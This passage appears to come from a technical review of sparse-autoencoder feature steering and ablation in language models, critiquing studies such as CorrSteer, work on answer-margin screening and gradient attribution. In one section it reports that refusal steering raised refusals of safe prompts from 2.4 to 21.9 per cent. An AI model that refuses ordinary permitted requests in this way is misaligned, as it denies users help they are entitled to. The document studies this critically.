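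The gains on MMLU also depend on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with one feature per layer corrected 299 wrong answers but made 264 correct answers wrong. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

### Better answers or better formatting

An MMLU answer counts as correct only if the model's output token is the right letter, and Gemma-2-2B often writes something other than A, B, C or D. A feature that is active when the model is about to write an option letter will therefore correlate with correct answers, even if it has nothing to do with which letter is right.

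Many of the selected features fit this description. The feature with the highest correlation on MMLU (0.40) responds to input fields in forms, according to its automatic label. Another, labeled as a feature for structured data, has a correlation of 0.39 and was also the best feature in its layer on MMLU-Pro.

If formatting explains the gain from steering, forcing the unsteered model to choose one of the four letters should help about as much. Forcing a letter raised its accuracy from 52.2 to 55.4 per cent. Cho and colleagues conclude that the gain goes beyond formatting, because the steered model reached 56.3 per cent in the same run without being forced. But that run was better than most, and the steered model averaged 55.5 per cent over five runs, almost the same as the unsteered model's score with forced letters.

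The results on MMLU-Pro are more direct because they include accuracy both when the model could write anything and when it had to choose an option letter. Steering with features selected on MMLU-Pro raised accuracy from 14.0 to 17.6 per cent in the free-form setting, but only from 30.3 to 31.0 per cent when the model had to choose a letter. Features selected on MMLU raised free-form accuracy on MMLU-Pro even more, to 19.7 per cent. These features probably help the model with the format that the two benchmarks share.

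Cho and colleagues also steered without the 11 features whose labels mention structure or formatting. The other 14, with labels about subjects such as medicine and chemistry, still raised MMLU accuracy to 55.1 per cent. This is limited evidence that the gain comes from knowledge rather than formatting, because a label describes the text that activates a feature, not the effect of adding its direction to the model. The score is also slightly below what the model achieves without steering when it is forced to answer with a letter. Steering with these 14 features while forcing a letter would test whether they do more than fix the answer format.

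This kind of steering can only change general tendencies, such as how readily the model answers with a letter or how much it relies on information it has already computed. The added vector is the same for every question, so it cannot indicate that the answer to one question is B and the answer to the next is D.

### Refusals, random features and features of failure

The large gain on HarmBench has a similar explanation. A small classifier that detects refusals provides the verdict, and the selected features correlate with it at about 0.7. CorrSteer reads these features from the model's own reply, so any feature that is active in the wording of a refusal will correlate with refusing. Adding such a feature makes the model refuse more often, but not necessarily for better reasons.

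In Cho and colleagues' test of different steering strengths, the normal strength made the model more inclined to refuse in general. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 46.4 to 60.4 per cent (39 more of 280), and refusals of safe prompts from a separate benchmark rose from 2.4 to 21.9 per cent (33 more of 169). The second increase contradicts their claim that over-refusal remains low. At double strength, the model broke down and refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

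As controls, the team ran the whole procedure with shuffled verdicts and again with randomly chosen features. MMLU accuracy fell to 6.2 and 6.3 per cent, respectively. When the model was forced to answer with a letter, both controls still scored only about 28.6 per cent, close to chance. Cho and colleagues conclude that selecting features by correlation is essential.

These controls show that the selected features are much better than features that ruin the model, but a good control would leave the model roughly intact. It is also unclear why the damage was so severe, because only one layer had a feature above the selection threshold when the verdicts were shuffled, and steering with a single feature chosen using the real verdicts changed accuracy by less than a point.

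A fairer comparison would change the residual stream by the same amount in a random direction. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used this control on three models. Random directions reduced vocabulary variety by about a third, but they rarely caused the particular damage that feature directions did. Suppressing three features together in a small Qwen model produced placeholder text instead of content in 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount.

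Features that correlate with failure were even less useful in CorrSteer. Subtracting the direction of the most negatively correlated feature in every layer lowered accuracy from 52.2 to 49.5 per cent on MMLU and from 75.4 to 12.2 per cent on unambiguous BBQ questions. If these features caused errors, subtracting their directions should have raised accuracy. One possible reason for the drop is that an SAE feature's activation is never negative, so subtracting its direction where the feature is already off puts the model in a state that the feature does not describe. Ablating the feature there would change nothing.

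### Screening for format before intervening

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tried to remove the influence of format before testing any feature's effect. They studied the 1B and 4B versions of Gemma 3 on eight multiple-choice datasets in subjects such as common sense, science and medicine. Their screen, described earlier, drops any feature that ranks above the 80th percentile on at least one of four measures of dependence on format and content.

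They measured effects with the answer margin

$$m = \ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $\ell$ is a logit, the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the wrong answer is the highest-scoring wrong letter. The model is right when the margin is positive. A change in the margin can reveal an effect too small to change the answer.

The team began with 81,304 features that helped to predict errors, confidence or uncertainty. Only 2,205 passed the screen and several other requirements, and the team kept the best 300. They then estimated how directly each feature $i$ favours one answer over the other:

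$$a_i\, d_i^\top (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where $u$ is the direction in the residual stream that raises a letter's logit. A feature may be more active on questions the model gets wrong while its own direction favours neither answer. It would then predict errors without directly pushing the model towards one. This step left 55 features.

For each feature, the researchers took the test prompts on which it was most active, up to ten per setting. They set the feature to zero, set it to its mean, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations. They did the same with randomly chosen features that were active on the test data.

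| Tokens edited | Features | Mean size of margin change | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question | Selected | 0.158 | 0.17% | 0.15% |
| Question | Random | 0.135 | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| Options | Selected | 0.216 | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| Options | Random | 0.159 | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| Final prompt token | Selected | 0.154 | 0.16% | 0.72% |
| Final prompt token | Random | 0.237 | 0.35% | 0.46% |

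The selected features moved the margin more than random ones when the team intervened at the question or the options, but less than random ones at the final token, even though the SAE's features predicted errors best there. Their average AUROC was 0.72 at the final token, 0.66 at the options and 0.57 at the question.

The two sets also differed in other ways. For example, the edits were typically smaller for the selected features. After the team adjusted for these differences, the advantage shrank. It remained clear for the options but not for the question or for the two combined.

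Editing the selected features very rarely corrected a wrong answer. In more than 41,000 edits across the question and the options, it did so 35 times, and it made a right answer wrong 36 times. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that editing the selected features corrected a significantly larger share of errors than editing random ones did. But they tried five edits on each pair of feature and prompt, and the 35 corrections came from only 14 pairs, while the 8 corrections from random features came from 8 pairs. At least one edit corrected the answer in 0.17 per cent of all pairs for the selected features and 0.14 per cent for the random ones.

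The direction of the effect was also unstable. Some edits helped the right answer and others hurt it, so the average change in the margin was close to zero. Raising a feature by larger amounts produced steadily larger effects in only about half of the pairs. When the team reworded the template or reordered the options, the selected features were not clearly more likely than random ones to keep shifting the margin in the same direction. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that these features influence the competition between answers in a particular context and are not a general mechanism behind errors.

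### What a failed screen means

The team compared their features with those from an adapted version of HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. At the final prompt token, HalluSAE picks features whose directions favour one answer over another, and trains an error classifier on them. Of the 711 features its classifiers used, 679 (95.5 per cent) failed the format screen in every setting where they appeared.

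The 95.5 per cent figure needs a baseline, because the screen ranks features against one another. If a feature's four percentiles were independent, it would have a 59 per cent chance of exceeding the 80th percentile on at least one. Nourbakhsh and colleagues' own search also discarded 97 per cent of its candidates, although for a wider set of reasons. The HalluSAE features seem unusually dependent on format and content, but 95.5 per cent is not the share that are artefacts.

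Intervening on HalluSAE's features changed the margin by 1.76 on average, about eleven times as much as intervening on the screened features at the same token, but did not correct a detectably larger share of errors than intervening on random features. HalluSAE's features were typically active on 58 per cent of prompts, compared with about 0.1 per cent for the screened and random features. A feature that is active on most prompts can have a large effect on the scores without being related to which answer is right. HalluSAE's classifiers predicted only slightly better than classifiers that used 100 random active features, with an average AUROC of 0.775 compared with 0.761.

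### Features that respond and features that drive

A feature's activation depends on the SAE's encoder, but the effect of steering with it depends on its decoder direction and on the layers that follow. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score activation and steering effect separately. For each feature, they list the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it were passed directly to the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list.

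For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They take the listed token that the model now ranks highest and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ over the unsteered model.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. If the same holds for features that match a verifier, a feature that matches a rule about the input is more likely to detect something in the input than to work well for steering.

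One early feature responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary", and only occasionally wrote "primary" itself. A later feature for "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When they amplified it at the right strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

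The "primary" feature is a poor steering direction, but the experiment suggests that later layers use it, because they predict a word that often follows "primary". A model may therefore still use a feature that has a low output score, since the score shows only that amplifying the feature does little to make the model write the word the feature detects.

Arad and colleagues found that choosing features by output score improved steering. They used AxBench, in which a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the intended concept. Excluding features with an output score below 0.1 raised the combined rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement, but it compares these results with lower scores published by the benchmark's creators. Compared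 with the team's own unfiltered runs, the ratings rose by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Asking the model to include the concept, instead of steering it, scored about 1.07.

### Interpretability and steering success

An SAE whose features are easy to describe is only slightly more likely to steer well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on how well automatic descriptions of its features predicted the features' activations, and on how well the features steered in AxBench. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.298 (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.42), so in about 65 per cent of pairs the more interpretable SAE also steered better. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and absent or slightly negative among the densest.

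These figures compare whole SAEs, so they do not show whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next token, which improved steering on all three models. They report that interpretability no longer correlated with steering after this selection, with a rank correlation of −0.069. But that correlation is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. An SAE that already steers well has less room to improve, so it could still have a higher final score despite a smaller improvement.

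### Medical hazards that a probe can detect

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in a medical setting that a strong internal signal does not guarantee a way to correct errors. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model detected 65 of the hazards (45 per cent), although a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

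The team trained an SAE on the activations and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They then set the top 20 features to their average level on the hazards the model had detected, and in another test they doubled that level. Neither edit corrected any of the 79 missed hazards or disrupted any of the 65 detected ones.

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but they calculate it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC. When both are measured by accuracy, the probe scored 96 per cent and the model 70 per cent. Some of the remaining gap arises because the verifier, a list of key phrases such as "call your doctor", missed replies that advised contacting the patient's healthcare provider. With a better list, the model's detection rate rose to 73 per cent.

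The probe's score may also overstate what the model has learned about medicine. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones. The remaining cases in both groups were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only whether a physician wrote the case would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe scored 0.96 even at the earliest layer, which suggests much of the signal was in the wording.

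The SAE result is hard to interpret because the SAE was poor. The team trained it on only about 63,000 tokens from the same 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on each token. Nearly a quarter of the features were associated with hazards, so the association is weak evidence about any one feature. The edits may also have been too weak to affect the output, since setting random features had no effect either. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. Testing a feature already known to affect the output would help distinguish these explanations.

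The most successful intervention did not use an SAE. It added the difference between the model's average activations on detected and missed hazards to layer 23 at high strength. This corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and disrupted 4 of the 65 detected ones. At half that strength, a random direction did more harm than good, so the effect probably depends on the direction. However, the team calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on. The counts also cover only real hazards, where making the model recommend urgent care more often would help, even if it also raised false alarms on harmless messages.

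### When the correlation points to a useful intervention

Features chosen by correlation can also steer well, especially when the verdict describes the topic of a text. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They scored each match with a version of F1 that treats every tag as equally rare, which avoids the base-rate problem described earlier. With their settings, a false positive for a tag on 1 per cent of posts counts about ten times as much as in ordinary F1, so the method strongly favours precise features.

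They removed features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. On AxBench, these features steered nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen report that features they chose by correlation alone were also surprisingly good at producing the topics of their tags. This is consistent with the results of Arad and colleagues, who sampled features at random, because the best few matches out of thousands may steer well even if activations are a poor guide for most features.

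The difference between topics and correct answers probably matters more than the choice of statistic. A tag such as "baseball" describes a property that a text has whether the model reads it or writes it, so a feature that detects the topic has a good chance of also promoting it. Refusals and answer formats are similar, because the verdict depends on the reply's wording. Correctness depends on how the reply relates to the question, so no fixed change to the model can make it choose the right letter every time, the way one can make it write about baseball. Steering with the code features described earlier had a similar limitation, since it broke more programs than it fixed.

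Even for wording, the effect can change with the steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model disclaims being human. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of its replies to questions about its identity. With moderate amplification, it often answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, although most of those replies were not fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared. A researcher who tested only one strength could have reached a quite different conclusion about what the feature does.

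Removing features one at a time can also hide an effect. Suppressing the three features together produced placeholder text, but suppressing them one at a time at the same strength had almost no effect on recipes or car-repair instructions. The other features may have compensated, as may also have happened with the Expr counter. Even when a feature has an effect, a higher correlation does not guarantee a larger effect. Guo and colleagues analyse this gap between correlation and effect mathematically.

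## Why a correlation does not determine the effect of changing a feature

A correlation describes how a feature and a verifier's verdict vary together while the model processes ordinary text. Steering and ablation change one feature and hold the rest of the activation fixed, which almost never happens in ordinary text. Guo and colleagues work out how much the effect of such a change can differ from what the correlation suggests, and why.

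### Two entries with the same value

Their simplest example is a model whose activation has two entries that are equal on every example. The output is the second entry:

$$x = (x_1, x_2), \qquad x_1 = x_2, \qquad F(x) = x_2 .$$

An example with the activation (2, 2) has an output of 2, and one with (3, 3) has an output of 3. A linear probe that reads only the first entry therefore predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1. Adding 1 to the first entry of (2, 2) gives (3, 2), which still has an output of 2. The true effect of steering is therefore zero, although the probe's slope would predict an increase of 1.

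Testing on held-out data, shuffling the labels or stratifying the examples would not reveal the problem, because the two entries are equal on every example. Real activations are almost as redundant. Guo and colleagues estimate that the rest of the activation at the last prompt token predicts about 99 per cent of the variation along a typical selected feature's direction.

### What ordinary examples leave open

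Now consider a family of models, one for each value of a number $t$:

$$F_t(x) = x_2 + t\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

On every ordinary example the bracket is zero, so all these models have the same outputs, correlations, t-statistics and probe coefficients. But adding 1 to the first entry changes the output by $t$, which is 0 in the original model, 1 in a model that uses only the first entry, and −5 in a third model.

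Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the examples never differ along a direction $v$, and let $x^{(1)}$ be the activation on one of them. Adding $t\,v\cdot(x - x^{(1)})$ to the output changes nothing on the examples, but it changes the effect of steering along $v$. Unless the average edit is a combination of differences between examples, the data alone cannot determine the size or even the sign of its effect.

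The experiments compared prompts in groups of at most eleven. The differences between eleven prompts' activations span at most ten dimensions, while the activation at each token has hundreds or thousands of entries. In the median case, more than 99.9 per cent of a steering edit's length lay outside the span of those differences.

Eleven prompts is very few. A larger, more varied set would cover more directions, and if the examples varied in every direction, the proof would no longer apply. Even then, one feature's correlation would not determine the effect of changing that feature. Suppose the two entries in the first example differed by a little random noise. A regression on both entries could then show that only the second matters, but a probe on the first entry alone would still predict an effect of nearly 1.

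Researchers who have the model's weights can calculate how the output responds to each entry, so they don't need to infer the effect from examples.

### Intervention attribution and the three parts of the gap

The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ is a list of slopes, one for each entry of the activation. Each slope gives the change in output per unit of change in that entry. If an intervention adds $\Delta(x)$ to the activation, multiplying each entry's change by its slope and adding up the products gives a first-order prediction of the effect. Intervention attribution is the average of this prediction over examples:

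$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big].$$

One backward pass per prompt, the same calculation used in training, gives all the slopes. In the two-entry example, the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the attribution is correctly 0.

A probe makes a different prediction. Suppose it reads the activation along a direction $d$ and has a slope of $\beta$. If the intervention changes that reading by $m$ on average, the probe implies a change of $\rho = m\beta$. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between the two predictions has exactly three parts:

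$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{m\,(\beta - v\cdot\bar g)}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{(m v - \bar\Delta)\cdot\bar g}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta - \bar\Delta)\cdot(\nabla F - \bar g)\big]}_{\text{edit and sensitivity}} .$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient, $\bar\Delta$ is the average edit, and $v$ gives how much each entry of the activation typically changes when the probe's reading rises by 1.

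The curvature term arises because the probe fits a straight line across prompts, while the gradient is the slope at each prompt. Suppose $x$ is −1 or 1 equally often and the output is $x^3$. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points.

The omitted-variable term accounts for everything that usually changes with the feature but that the intervention does not change. In the two-entry example, $v$ is (1, 1) and the edit is (1, 0). They differ in the second entry, which the model uses.

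The last term matters for ablation, which makes a bigger change where the feature is more active. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often, the output is $x^2/4$, and the researcher sets $x$ to zero. The average edit is −1 and the average slope is 0.5, so multiplying them would suggest an effect of −0.5. But the edit changes only the examples where $x$ is 2 and the slope is 1, so the average attribution is −1. For steering with a fixed vector, the last term is zero.

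The table adds the actual effect of each full edit to Guo and colleagues' three examples:

| Output and edit | Probe predicts | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $x^3$, add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Second of two equal entries, add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x^2/4$, set $x$ to zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe is right, but the attribution is twice as large as it should be because the slope falls as $x$ approaches zero. Attribution is only reliable when the slope stays roughly constant throughout the edit, so its accuracy for full-sized interventions has to be tested experimentally.

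### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks include recalling capitals, giving antonyms, continuing a pattern and doing arithmetic. The output is the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer. To choose features, they used FDFI, a statistical method that scores each feature's importance while allowing for overlap between features.

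The researchers compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length. When they instead pooled the prompts within a task, differences in answer and length accounted for a median of 63 to 82 per cent of a probe's coefficient, depending on the model. A correlation across a whole task may therefore mostly reflect which answer was right and how long the prompt was.

For steering at the last prompt token, the median ratio of attribution to probe coefficient was 2.8 to 4.6 per cent. Some of this gap is noise, since a probe fitted to a few prompts can have a large coefficient by chance. In a simulation where the two quantities were truly equal, noise alone reduced the median ratio to 7 to 23 per cent. The observed ratios were lower than in all 20,000 simulated datasets, so noise does not explain the whole gap, but the true gap is probably smaller than the measured one. Among the 141 pairs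 of feature and task where both quantities clearly differed from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

Gradient-based attribution matched the effect of very small steering steps almost perfectly. This mainly confirms that the calculation is correct, because both measure the same slope, and the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 per cent. Ablating a feature is a harder test. When ablation had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe.

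Random guessing would get about half the signs right. The probe did worse because it used only the last prompt token, and many of the features were active only at earlier tokens. For those features it predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all prompt tokens rarely had this problem, but their predicted signs still disagreed with the attribution's in 34 to 54 per cent of cases on GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, and in about 16 per cent on Llama.

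One example from Guo and colleagues uses the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the highest-ranked feature raised the probability to only 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

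Most researchers use a correlation to rank features, not to predict the size of an effect. Guo and colleagues therefore also checked how often each method's top-ranked feature was the one with the strongest steering response per unit, across 28 combinations of model and task. Random choice would pick that feature in about 3.3 of the 28.

| Ranked by | Small step | Maximum activation | Twice the maximum | Five times the maximum |
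|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FDFI statistic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Probe coefficient | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Attribution | 28 | 16 | 10 | 5 |

The observational scores did no better than chance at any steering strength. Attribution did much better, but lost most of its advantage at the strengths researchers often use. Galichin and colleagues, for example, steered at twice each feature's maximum.

In a further test, ablating sets of up to ten features chosen by attribution had a larger effect on new prompts than ablating sets chosen by correlation. This held in all 28 combinations. Attribution did not reliably outperform FDFI. The test measures only the size of the effect, so a set that ruins the answer scores as well as one that improves it. A researcher who wants better answers also needs to check the sign of the effect, as CorrSteer does when it tries each candidate feature on validation questions.

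### When the outcome is a verifier's verdict

The log-probability of a known answer changes smoothly with the activations, so it has a gradient, but a verifier's verdict on a sampled answer has none, because the model first picks its tokens and a program then returns 0 or 1. If the model always picks the most likely token, a small edit usually leaves the answer and its verdict unchanged. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, steering by a feature's maximum activation changed the most likely first token of the answer only 5 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

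When a study has measured correctness, Guo and colleagues advise refitting the probe to the log-probability before comparing it with the attribution. This works well when there is only one right answer. But a programming problem has many correct solutions, so making one reference solution more likely does not necessarily make the model more likely to pass.

If the model samples its answers at random, the natural replacement is the probability of passing,

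$$P(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,R(y),$$

where $y$ runs over all possible answers and $R(y)$ is the verdict. This does change smoothly. Since the slope of $p$ equals $p$ times the slope of $\log p$, the first-order effect of an edit on one problem is

$$\alpha_{\text{pass}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(y)\;\Delta\cdot\nabla\log p(y \mid x)\big].$$

A researcher can estimate how changing a feature affects the verifier's result by sampling rollouts, running the verifier on each, and averaging. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of estimate to update a model's weights. It needs many more backward passes than Guo and colleagues' method and is much noisier. If every sampled rollout fails, the estimate is zero regardless of the change's actual effect.

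An attribution for passing the verifier also reflects the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier rejects "180 minutes" when the expected answer is "3 hours", an edit that makes the model prefer hours has a positive attribution for passing, even though the model is no better at solving the problem.

### Effects that change with the context

Attribution averages over prompts, which can hide differences in a feature's effect between prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated each feature in many contexts in Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting changes in output across the whole vocabulary. Few features consistently pushed the output in one direction. Features involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt had effects that varied especially widely, as one would expect if the word they help produce depends on the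 prompt.

Features can have a large effect on accuracy without correlating with the verdict. In one task, the model had to learn from examples which label goes with which random words. Hoang and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly and looked for features active on at least 90 per cent of them. Every verdict in this sample was a pass, so no feature could correlate with the verdict. Yet removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength reduced it only to 93.6 per cent. A search for features that separate right from wrong answers could easily miss those that the model needs for every answer.

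### Backups and counterweights

An ablation can also have a small effect because other parts of the model compensate for it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes components that seem irrelevant while the model is intact and matter only once others are removed. Its method first removes a main set of components, then ranks the rest by how much their own ablation effects grow. The method recovered the known backup components in a well-studied GPT-2 circuit that predicts the recipient in unfinished sentences such as "John gave a drink to".

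Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already under way before any ablation. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. They then weakened these neurons' true-or-false signal by degrees and measured the contribution of later neurons. Within the normal range, a later neuron's contribution followed a straight line:

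$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Of 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ that clearly differed from zero, and in 52 of these the slope was negative. Such a direction works as a counterweight. Suppose its own contribution is 0.3 and its slope is −1. It then lowers the score for the right answer by 0.7 in the intact model, and raises it by 0.3 once the signal is gone. Removing the signal therefore costs one unit less than the signal was contributing.

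Both kinds of compensation may occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads one at a time from a small Pythia model. As each head was removed, backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing the copied word stopped suppressing it.

With SAE features, the amount of compensation may also depend on the SAE. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that respond to a single word. This significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. The word's rank, read from the same layer, stayed within twice its original value for 96 to 98 per cent of features in two Llama-based models and 62 to 71 per cent in two Gemma 2 models. The researchers attribute this difference to the different families of SAE, but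 the language models also differed. A comparison on a single model, Gemma-3-1B, is more convincing. The figure was 91 per cent with one kind of SAE and 68 per cent with another.

A null result for a single feature, as with the grammar features, is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

### Edits outside the normal range

Strong steering has the opposite weakness, since it may produce an effect that never occurs in normal use. Suppose a model's activations always lie on a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is off the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that for most curved arrangements, swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the arrangement. It also finds that SAE reconstructions differ measurably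 from natural activations.

A straight line between two natural points can also leave the circle. The midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre rather than 1. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) avoids this by mapping the curve the activations lie on and then steering along it.

Setting an activation to zero may also be a larger change than it sounds. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to 4 removes the difference between the statements. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting it to zero on the true statement gives

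$$\lambda = \frac{0 - 4}{6 - 4} = -2 ,$$

well past the value for the false statement, which is −1. They found that the straight-line relationship broke down beyond −1. An ordinary SAE feature that is off for false statements does not have this problem, because zero is one of its normal values.

Reconstruction error can affect the result as well. Guo and colleagues edit the original activation $x$, the form recommended earlier. Hoang and colleagues did the same when they measured accuracy, but for their comparison of effects they ran the model on the reconstruction $\hat x$ both with and without the feature. In symbols, the two measurements are

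$$F(x - z_i d_i) - F(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F(\hat x - z_i d_i) - F(\hat x).$$

Researchers can measure the effect of removing a feature by subtracting its contribution from either the original activation or the autoencoder's reconstruction, then comparing the model's output before and after the subtraction. Neither method counts the reconstruction error as part of the feature's effect, but the two can give different results. Suppose the output is $F(x) = x^2/4$, the activation is 2, the reconstruction is 1.6 and the feature's contribution is 1. Removing the feature changes the output by −0.75 when starting from the activation and by −0.55 when starting from the reconstruction. Comparing the output for the edited reconstruction with the output for the original activation would give −0.91, which includes the effect of the reconstruction error.

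### Features that serve later tokens

A feature that has no effect on the next-token prediction may still affect later predictions. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) identify three ways in which training can produce a feature at a given token. The feature may help predict the next token. It may help with predictions at later tokens that attend back to this one, which they call pre-caching. It may also appear because the model uses the same weights at every token, so a computation that is useful at some tokens also runs at others where it is not, which they call circuit sharing.

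They separated these influences while training an Othello model. For squares that do not affect which moves are legal next, the influence of next-token prediction was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two influences were positive. The model still represented these squares, though less accurately than the ones that mattered for the next move. Through circuit sharing, training can put information at a token where it is not useful.

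Retraining a large model to do this would be too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B they used ablation. If $D_j$ is the size of the change in the model's prediction of token $j$ when they ablate a feature at token $i$, they compute

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} D_j}{D_{i+1}} .$$

A feature that changes the next prediction by 0.01 and each of the following 40 by 0.005 has a $Q$ of 20. Features related to code and other formal text were more likely to have an extremely high or low $Q$. When the team steered with high-$Q$ features, the model wrote more code and punctuation. The ratio describes the finished model and is only a rough guide to how the feature arose during training.

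Measuring only the next token would therefore underestimate the effects of some of the features that matter most for code. A verifier that runs the finished program can detect those effects but cannot show at which token they occurred.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, pass each feature's decoder direction through the next layer's attention weights to see whether the feature changes what its own token attends to or how strongly later tokens attend to it. A feature can do either without promoting any recognisable word, so a list of the words it promotes would not reveal its function.

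### Removing every linear trace of a property

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by removing a property, rather than a single feature, from the activations. In *Amnesic Probing* (posted in 2020, published in 2021), Elazar and colleagues did this for properties such as part of speech in the language model BERT. They found a mismatch between a probe's accuracy and the model's reliance on a property. Guo and colleagues' decomposition explains this mismatch precisely for linear probes.

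The original method finds a direction that a probe can use, removes it, trains a new probe, and repeats until probes fail. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) studies two more direct alternatives. For a yes-or-no property, mean projection takes the difference between the average activations of the two groups, scales it to a length of 1 to get $u$, and removes that component:

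$$x' = x - (u\cdot x)\,u .$$

In the two-entry example, the groups differ along (1, 1). Removing that direction takes the information out of both entries, so the output no longer varies. The model uses the property, even though changing the first entry alone has no effect. Amnesic probing tests whether the model needs any linear copy of the information at that layer, so it would catch duplicates that ablating a single feature misses. Later layers could still recompute the property from other information.

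Removing a property also removes whatever else lies along the same directions. Suppose passing answers tend to be longer, and the model represents length but not correctness. The difference between the average activations of passing and failing answers would then largely reflect length, and removing it could change the model's output a great deal. Matching the passing and failing answers on length before computing the averages would reveal that this change should not be attributed to correctness. Removing the same number of random directions for comparison would not reveal this, because random directions carry little information about length.
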